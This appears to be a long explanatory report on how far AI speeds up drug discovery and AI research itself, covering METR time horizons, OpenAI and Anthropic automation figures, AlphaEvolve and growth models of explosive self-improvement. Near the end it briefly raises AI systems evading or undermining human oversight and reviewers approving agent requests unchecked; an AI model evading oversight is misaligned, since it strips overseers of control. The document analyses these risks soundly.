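Chemists who can predict which compounds will fail do not have to make them. Kazimi reports that such predictions increasingly guide what Nimbus makes. The clearest figures come from Insilico, whose programmes from 2021 to 2024 took about 13 months on average to reach a candidate, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates*. One took nine months. Insilico supplied these numbers and chose the industry average it compares them with. Nobody ran the same programmes without AI, so it is uncertain how much time AI saved.

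Avoiding failed trials would save far more. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that nearly 90% of AI-discovered molecules pass phase 1, compared with 40–65% historically, but that only about 40% pass phase 2, which is the usual rate. If the old phase 1 rate was 50%, about 20 of every 100 drugs entering trials would have passed both phases. At the new rate about 36 would, so patients would get more new medicines even though trials were no shorter.

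The evidence for this gain is thin. It comes from 75 molecules, most of which had not finished their trials. Critics also note that most of the molecules targeted well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely with or without AI. IQVIA's newer phase 1 figure of 75% covers only AI-enabled programmes at small companies.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests why the advantage disappears in phase 2. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that behave well in the body. Phase 2 tests whether blocking the target helps patients, and AI has not yet made that more likely. Two setbacks described in *AI in Drug Discovery* fit this explanation. Recursion's drug REC-994 had limited effect, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach was weak. Rentosertib tests AI's ability to identify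 good targets more directly than most AI drugs do, because software ranked its target as well as designing its molecule.

### Calculating instead of testing

Calculation can replace some physical tests. When one of Nimbus's compounds was at risk of blocking hERG, a protein that helps keep the heart in rhythm, the company's scientists built a model in nine days to predict the compounds' acidity and used it to solve the problem. The best-known advance of this kind had come by 2020 with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, whose developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

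Kelly answers that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does. Omissions matter less for narrow questions, so a chemist can estimate how acidic a compound is without modeling the liver. But a simulation meant to predict whether a drug will help a patient can't leave out much of the body.

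In work on rentosertib, Ren and colleagues used data from patients' lungs to simulate switching off TNIK in scar-forming cells. The simulation predicted a change in one signalling pathway, and laboratory tests later found that change. No simulation replaced any of the drug's trials in people.

A blood test might shorten trials without simulating patients. In the phase 2a trial, levels of a protein linked to scarring fell during treatment, and fell further in patients whose lungs improved more. If doctors could rely on a measure like this, they might learn within weeks whether a drug was working. But to show that it is reliable, researchers would have to follow patients long enough to see who gets better.

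### Running more tests at once

Laboratory robots can work all night and handle far more samples than a technician can, but they cannot make cells grow faster. In one of rentosertib's tests, laboratory staff grew lung cells for several days, added the drug and a substance that triggers scarring, and measured the result on the eighth day. A robot could run a thousand of these tests at once, but they would still take eight days. If each round depends on the results of the last, a laboratory can run about 45 rounds a year, however many robots it has. An AI that learns more from each round would then be more useful than extra robots. Insilico lists robotics among the tools used to develop rentosertib but doesn't say how much time it saved, so the drug is poor evidence of what automated laboratories can do.

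Parallel trials are a better answer to Kelly, because his argument concerns delay. If companies started ten times as many equally good drugs each year, about ten times as many would eventually come out each year, even if each still took nine years. Running one trial at many hospitals also saves time. Insilico's Chinese trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites within nine months, or about three per site. Its American trial, which had a target of 60 patients according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, began recruiting the same summer and was still enrolling two years later.

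The number of patients limits how many drugs can be tested. Ren and colleagues cite an American rate of 6.8 new cases of the disease per 100,000 people a year, or about 23,000 a year nationwide. Twenty trials the size of nerandomilast's would need about that many patients. Researchers can also recruit people diagnosed in earlier years and people abroad, but many patients are too ill to take part or do not want to. If AI supplied hundreds of promising drugs for the disease, someone would still have to decide which few to test.

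### Who took the five steps

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Insilico's scientists, who chose lung fibrosis and limited the search to one class of proteins. |
| Having the idea | PandaOmics ranked TNIK first, and Chemistry42 generated candidate molecules within limits that scientists had set. Chemists chose which to make and helped to improve them. |
| Testing it | Chemists, laboratory staff and doctors, with the volunteers and patients who took the drug. |
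| Checking the result | Doctors and patients in the phase 3 trial, which has only just begun. Regulators would then judge the results. |
| Putting it to use | Nobody yet. |

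## How much research AI does inside the companies that build it

AI researchers do almost all their experiments on computers, so an AI system can write the code for an experiment, start it and read the results without a laboratory. A drug trial, by contrast, has to wait for patients' bodies to respond. AI companies also have an unusual reason to automate their research, because better AI could speed up the work that leads to the next model. If AI is taking over any branch of technology, these companies' research departments are a likely place to see it first.

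### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. The company uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. So a person still chooses the problem and defines the task. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI *researcher* by March 2028.

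Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs over many steps. Before June, the research organisation's agents ran for less total time than its people worked. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

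The August figure is based on running time, which measures how much researchers use agents. It doesn't show that agents did three quarters of the research, because an agent can run all night on a bad idea or finish in twenty minutes what would take a person two hours.

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments. The number per active experimenter in August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, though it also had far more computing power by then. Several teams used to hold office hours where colleagues could bring broken experiments, but attendance fell so far during 2026 that one team stopped holding them. Researchers were apparently asking their agents for help instead. This is a smaller piece of evidence, but it is harder to explain by the increase in computing power.

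OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they produced more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. This fits the company's statement that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a decision takes few words. A research director can choose a year's work in one sentence, while the code for it may fill thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the agents' output even if they made half the decisions.

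Agents' success rates are more informative. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The Rundown AI gives newer figures from a November OpenAI report. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46%. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%.

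Better models may not account for all of that rise, because researchers also changed what they delegated. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only about 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. If a researcher gave an agent equal numbers of each, it would succeed about 52% of the time. If four in five were training-run checks, it would succeed about 68% of the time without any improvement in the model.

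### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by giving different models the same tasks. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays skilled programmers and machine-learning engineers to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed.
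2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They also estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

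Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 27-hour horizon would typically finish a 27-hour task in much less time. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the model's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

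The people METR times are also new to the work, so an employee who knows the project may need far less than two hours for a "two-hour task". And each task comes with complete instructions and a clear test of success.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the horizon by a given amount is harder at some lengths than at others. For AI models, two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally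 difficult, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early progress was therefore less impressive than it looked on the chart, while recent doublings reflect real increases in the difficulty of tasks that models can do.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues, more damagingly, that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success, a more useful standard for anyone who has to rely on the result. For the same models, the horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own researchers' requests, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

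Part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled as written, an objection Naam discusses. But the gap is also large at METR's usual standard of 50% success. If OpenAI's agents succeed at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon is probably around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. The benchmark shows that AI is improving very quickly at well-specified work, but it overstates the length of the ordinary office research tasks that a manager can delegate without supervision.

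### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Many researchers expect to keep their jobs because of their research taste, or sense of what is worth trying. Claude's work on the zeta function suggested that AI has some research taste too. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure it directly in *TasteVal*.

The study used eight open-ended AI research tasks and recruited 24 human experts. On each task, a researcher had to design an experiment, draw a conclusion from the result, and decide what to try next. The same coding agent ran every experiment, so better programmers had no advantage, and the study compared judgements about what to test and what the results showed.

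Jaffe and Sherburn then compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, the processing power used to run experiments. If the best human attempt took 100 hours of chip time to reach a result, Opus 5.5 took about 43. AI's efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, AI would have matched the best human attempts three or four months before Opus 5.5.

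This result is evidence against the view that people will remain better than AI at choosing experiments. The standard was demanding, since beating the best attempt is harder than beating the average expert. The skill is also very useful in practice. An AI that programs faster still has to wait for its experiments to run, but one that needs fewer experiments leaves chips free for others. On these tasks, choosing experiments as well as Opus 5.5 gave the same benefit as having 2.3 times the chips.

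However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the eight tasks, and a model that picks good experiments for a given goal may still be poor at choosing goals. METR tested something closer to choosing goals when it asked models to design new tests of AI ability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

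The two results are compatible. Someone designing a useful test of AI has to know what other researchers don't yet know and would want to find out, and nobody can score that skill automatically. Companies improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for success and works best where a computer can recognise success. So "research taste" probably covers at least two skills, and AI has overtaken good researchers at the one that is easier to score.

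### How AlphaEvolve improved Google's computing

Faster and better choices matter only if they lead to something that a company uses. The clearest early example comes from Google. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that improves computer programs by a kind of artificial evolution:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that runs any version and gives it a score.
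2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database, along with a few other good ones for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt.
3. Google's Gemini models read the prompt and propose changes to the code. A smaller model offers many quick suggestions and a larger one offers fewer, better ones.
4. The evaluator runs each new version and scores it.
5. Good versions go into the database, along with some that are merely different, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. Then the cycle repeats.

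Most of the proposed changes are useless, but the evaluator throws them out, as Lean does with invalid proofs.

One problem was how to assign jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs a certain amount of processing and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no other job can use those processors. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for deciding which machine should take which job, and engineers tested it on records of past work before using it across the company. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, equivalent to seven machines in every thousand.

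AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers checked the change before adopting it. AlphaEvolve, which itself uses Gemini, also made the code for one of the basic calculations in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

AlphaEvolve can propose solutions and test them, but it can't start without a program that scores them. In 2025 a person had to recognise that stranded processors, left idle because their machines had run out of memory, were a problem worth solving, and then work out how to score a solution. In much of AI research, an idea can't be scored until a company has spent weeks training a model.

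### Why ten times faster work is not ten times faster research

Speeding up one step of a process saves little time overall if that step is a small part of the whole. In Gemini's training, making one calculation 23% faster cut the total time by only 1%, because that calculation took up about a twentieth of it. The same limit applied to AI in drug development, and it applies to AI that speeds up researchers.

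Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and agents can make 80% of the work ten times faster. Those eight weeks shrink to 0.8. The other two weeks are unchanged, so the project takes 2.8 weeks, and the overall speed-up is

10 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 3.6.

Even if the agents became infinitely fast, the project would still take two weeks, so the speed-up would be only fivefold. After the first improvement, the two unautomated weeks already make up 71% of the project. The company would then gain more from automating half of that work than from making its agents even faster at what they already do. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort.

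The compute needed for experiments is a second limit. Having ten times as many ideas is of little use to a company that has the compute to test only twice as many. A security measure at OpenAI incidentally showed how much demand there is for compute. On 7 August, the company restricted its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, to more secure computers after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the compute used for reinforcement-learning experiments on models of that class fell by 59%, and experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips, even if these were not their first choice.

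### Measuring the speed of progress at Anthropic

For these reasons, we can't tell from running time or task success whether AI is speeding up progress as a whole. Anthropic's index has the same limitation. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. The index weights tasks by how long they would take a person, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

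METR looked at the results of the research instead, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measurement used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. They compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

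| Estimate | Speed of improvement, compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, which would be roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

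Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR took no payment and openly criticised the redactions, even though it risked losing future access. Those are good reasons to give its judgement weight, but readers still have to take the 80% figure on trust.

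Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see one big jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. The scores may also exaggerate the change if Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which is one of METR's explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The most reasonable conclusion is that progress at Anthropic has sped up and that AI is a large part of the reason, but the estimate of "twice as fast" could easily be wrong by half in either direction. That estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, since those are what the tests measure.

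### How much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress is a large gain, even for a company whose staff use agents all day. She infers from the doubling that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, because they are only one of the things that make AI better.

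Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. For the total to double to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' work and from compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

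speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental compute).

With the same compute, tripling the speed takes nine times (3²) as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Because research has diminishing returns, the boost in labour also has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final estimate of the boost is tenfold, but it is very uncertain. It is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

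The agreement between the two numbers is weaker evidence than it seems. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster, but their tasks took 19% longer. METR (2026) estimates that some of the same programmers later saved about 18% of their time with newer tools, though the true figure could be zero. It also found that the trial had begun to miss the people and tasks that gain most from AI. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people are probably no better at judging their own speed.

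OpenAI researchers' answers to a different question imply a figure much lower than 12. The Rundown AI reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. If output is proportional to headcount, that trade implies that agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive.

The example of the ten-week project raises another doubt. Work can become ten times faster overall only if the part that AI doesn't speed up took less than a tenth of the original time. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August. Even if that quarter had taken no time, people would have had to do the rest more than seven times faster to reach a tenfold speed-up. That is possible, because agents also help with work that people lead, and Claude's share was growing quickly. But needing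 such a large speed-up suggests that either the doubling or one of Cotra's assumptions is too high.

Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, though readers can't see most of the analysis behind that finding.

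### What the researchers say about their own work

In interviews, OpenAI asked its researchers where a sample of the important ideas in GPT-6 Astra had come from, and they credited people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas.

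OpenAI interviewed its own employees, and it gains if its agents look impressive. But the researchers had a personal reason to credit themselves, so it is more believable when they credit Codex. People at Anthropic gave METR a more cautious account, saying that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

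Agents have taken over more of the execution than of any other part of research. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers now have, on average, at least four agents working at once at their daily peak. A person with four agents writes less code than before and spends more time giving instructions and reading the results.

As a result, the researchers give more of their attention to validation. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" (plausible but poor work) and of agents' weak research judgement. Mistakes can get through when output grows faster than checking. A day after releasing a set of mathematics manuscripts in October, OpenAI withdrew three because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. A similar mistake in an AI experiment could be harder to find, because no proof checker can verify that a new training method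 works.

In an example Anthropic describes, a data pipeline broke, and Claude diagnosed the fault, fixed it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer still made the final decision but did almost none of the work that led to it. How much control the engineer has depends on having time to review the evidence, and someone who receives forty such requests a day may approve them without checking.

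### Better ways to measure automation

Companies could publish other figures that would be harder to misread. One proposal is to track the share of research spending that goes to equipment and computing instead of people. If a company spends more and more on AI agents while its research staff stops growing, that is stronger evidence that AI is replacing researchers than employees' guesses about their own speed. But the share would also rise if the company ran bigger experiments, so the company would have to report computing for agents separately from computing for experiments.

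Researchers' timesheets could also show how much of the work AI does. If people spent nearly all their time choosing goals and reviewing results, outsiders could see that agents had taken over the work in between. Another proposal is to count incidents in which AI systems evade or undermine human oversight, since faster research is less welcome if people lose track of it. Naam argues that OpenAI has set a standard for disclosure that Google has begun to follow and Anthropic has not met.

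### Who took the five steps

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People set the research priorities at OpenAI. Google's engineers chose AlphaEvolve's problems and wrote the tests that defined success. |
| Having the idea | People, for the sampled ideas in GPT-6 Astra. Codex contributed to some of the key ideas in GPT-6.2 Astra, and Gemini models proposed AlphaEvolve's improvements. |
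| Testing it | Largely agents, which write the code and monitor the runs. People still step in on many of the longer tasks. |
| Checking the result | Researchers, with automatic tests where a computer can score the result. |
| Putting it to use | People decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. Agents do some of the engineering. |

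## A growth model in which automated research speeds itself up

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this is one speed-up at one company. It would matter far more if the better models sped up research again and growth in the whole economy rose too. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek built their 2026 growth model to find out how much automation that would take. Their best-known result is that growth could become explosive if AI did only about 13% of the tasks in every part of the economy.

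### Four earlier steps

1. **A historical pattern.** Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described history as a series of growth periods (foraging, farming, industry), each far faster than the last. In 2008 Hanson suggested that machine intelligence might start another, with the world economy doubling in weeks or months. The estimate extrapolates from only two earlier transitions.
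2. **A mechanism.** Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones put Good's argument into an equation with one variable. As Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the machine's ability explodes in that equation if returns to research increase. If they diminish, its ability keeps rising but the growth rate sinks towards zero.
3. **The rest of the economy.** In a 2021 report, Davidson asked whether AI workers could restart the loop that Kremer found in ancient history, by taking the place of a growing population.
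4. **Objections and data.** Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments against explosive growth and found it plausible but far from certain. With Anson Ho, they then estimated how much software improves in response to research. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this the most detailed study so far, and concludes that the returns may be high enough for an explosion but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

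A model with one kind of technology can use only one value of β, but ideas get harder to find much faster in some fields than in others. The 2026 model gives each field its own β and lets progress in one field help the others.

### Four sectors and two loops

The first sector produces final output, meaning the goods and services that people buy. The other three do research, one on AI software, one on the quality of computer chips, and one on everything else, from crops to engines. In each sector, AI does some of the tasks and people do the rest.

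The amount of work AI can do depends on the number of chips, the computing power of each chip, and how much work the software gets out of that power. An increase in any of these has the same effect as adding AI workers.

This creates a feedback loop between technologies. Better software increases the supply of AI labour, some of which works on software and some on chips, and better chips increase the supply again. The second loop is economic. More AI labour raises output, both directly and through general research, and a richer economy can buy more chips.

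### The condition for explosive growth

Growth becomes explosive if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1.

Each f is the share of a sector's tasks that AI does: fY for final output, fS for software research, fH for chip (hardware) research and fA for general research. Each β measures how quickly research in a field gets harder. α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings and equipment, and 1−α is the share that goes to labour. λ does not appear in the formula because it is assumed to be 1.

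To see where the terms come from, suppose AI labour rises by 1%, and follow the effects until they return to AI labour.

- **Software.** If AI does a share fS of the tasks, research effort rises by fS per cent. In the long run, 1% more effort raises the level of a technology by 1/β per cent, so software improves by fS/βS per cent.
- **Chip quality.** By the same reasoning, each chip improves by fH/βH per cent.
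- **Number of chips, through production.** AI labour in production eventually raises output by fY per cent, and the model assumes that spending on chips rises in proportion.
- **Number of chips, through general research.** General technology improves by fA/βA per cent. If labour's share is 0.6, a 1% improvement raises output by 1% at first. The extra output pays for equipment that adds another 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on, to a total of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67%. That is why this term is divided by 1−α.

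The sum of the four effects is the further rise in AI labour caused by the original 1%. If the sum is 0.5%, the next round adds 0.25%, then 0.125%, and the process dies away. If the sum is more than 1%, each round is larger than the one before.

For an economy with more kinds of technology, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the strength of every link in a matrix. In this model, growth explodes if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is greater than 1.

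### Working the condition

The paper's values are about 1 for βS, 0.2 for βH, 3.1 for βA and 0.6 for labour's share. The table applies them to four cases.

| Term | AI does 13.3% of tasks everywhere | 20% of chip research only | All software research only | All software research, 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output: fY | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Software: fS ÷ 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
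| Chip quality: fH ÷ 0.2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| General research: fA ÷ (0.6 × 3.1) | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |

When AI does the same share f everywhere, the sum is f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54), or 7.54f, which passes 1 when f is just over 13%. Chip research supplies two thirds of that total because its β is low. The sum would also pass 1 if AI did slightly more than 20% of chip research and nothing else.

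Fully automated software research puts the sum exactly on the boundary. Software would keep improving at a steady percentage rate even with no growth in chips or staff. A small error in βS, in either direction, would mean an explosion or a slowdown instead.

Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in final production, but the values above give a ratio of five. The ratio between chip research and general research is close to ten (5 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 9.3).

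In the model, growth speeds up even before automation reaches the 13% threshold at which it takes off. AI doing 8% of tasks would already double the economy's long-run growth rate. Each extra percentage point of automation adds more to growth than the last, because it strengthens every later round of the loop.

At the threshold, people would still do 87% of all tasks and 87% of research tasks. The model could therefore produce explosive growth long before AI did most of the inventing. However, AI labour would supply nearly all the *growth* in research effort, because the number of people rises slowly.

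### A singularity in six years

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years.

The sum for this case is 1.33, which is 0.33 above the boundary of 1. Automating 5% of tasks in chip research accounts for 0.25 of that excess. Without the 5% automation outside software, the sum would be exactly 1.

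The authors calibrated the simulation to the very fast recent trends in AI. They note that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. The simulation also leaves out weak links, and the authors call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

No company has yet automated all its software research. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August. If that quarter counted as fully automated, the software term would be 0.26 instead of 1.

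### How uncertain the software estimate is

Researchers can estimate βS by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. The first rate divided by the second is the return to research, and βS is 1 divided by that return. Cunningham, Halperin and colleagues use a yearly tripling for both, so the return and βS both equal 1. They also collect other estimates of software progress, which imply very different values of βS if research effort still triples each year.

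| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Implied βS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 times | All of AI development | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| 10 times | All of AI development | 2.1 | 0.48 |

The result of the six-year simulation depends heavily on which row of the table is right. With 5% automation elsewhere, the sum falls below 1 if βS is above about 1.5, and then there is no singularity. The 13% threshold varies only from 11.6% to 14.5% across the rows, because chip research has much more weight in the sum.

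Statistical studies give a similar range. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the return in three areas of AI research. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise.

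Estimates based on the historical data could be too high or too low. AI companies increased their computing power enormously while they improved their software, and some improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains with plenty of training compute but relatively small gains with little. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software might improve more slowly than it has. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, so the true return could be higher. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting how many people published papers, which is a poor guide to the effort inside a secretive company.

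A newer estimate is almost exactly at the boundary. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates progress in efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has already mastered, from progress in capability, which is how many tasks AI can do at all. Without that distinction, a model implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo the best AI researcher in the world. In Tadepalli's model, both kinds of progress must be fast enough. The estimated return is 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22).

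Tadepalli then drew values at random from the likely range of each input, and 49% of the draws produced a software-driven explosion. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced one, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. So the 49% mostly reflects how little anyone outside the AI companies knows about efficiency, and the companies could narrow the range a good deal by publishing their own figures.

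Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop is already strong enough. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Even if researchers' reports of a fourfold gain in productivity over roughly that period were accurate, each point would have added only about 9%, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

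### How much depends on chips

The 13% figure depends more on βH, which measures how quickly research on chips gets harder, than on the software assumptions people mostly argue about. If βH were 0.4, twice what the paper assumes, AI would have to do about 20% of tasks everywhere. If βH were 1, it would have to do 28%.

The value of 0.2 comes from the history of Moore's law, and it may be too low for this purpose. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in dollars, which includes spending on laboratory equipment as well as people. A chip company that gained a million AI researchers but no new equipment would probably get less from them than the historical ratio implies. Silicon chips will also eventually reach physical limits, and past progress can't be used to estimate how far away those limits are.

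Before this model came out, Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, gave rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. Its *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts them at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements, but the figure for software fits the model's result that software alone is a close call.

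### What the condition leaves out about time

The loops that look most likely to sustain themselves are also the slowest. A company can start using better software almost immediately, but it may need years to build a chip factory. The condition is the same whether a loop takes a week or five years.

The delay also depends on how far above 1 the sum is. Take fully automated software research by itself. If βS is below 1, the time until software becomes infinitely good is

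1 ÷ ((1 − βS) × starting growth rate).

Tripling each year corresponds to a continuous growth rate of about 1.1. At that rate, the model reaches infinity in 1.8 years if βS is 0.5, 9 years if it is 0.9, and 91 years if it is 0.99. If software improved by only 2% a year at the start, the last case would take 5,000 years. All four cases count as explosive. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that close to the threshold the explosion could take many decades.

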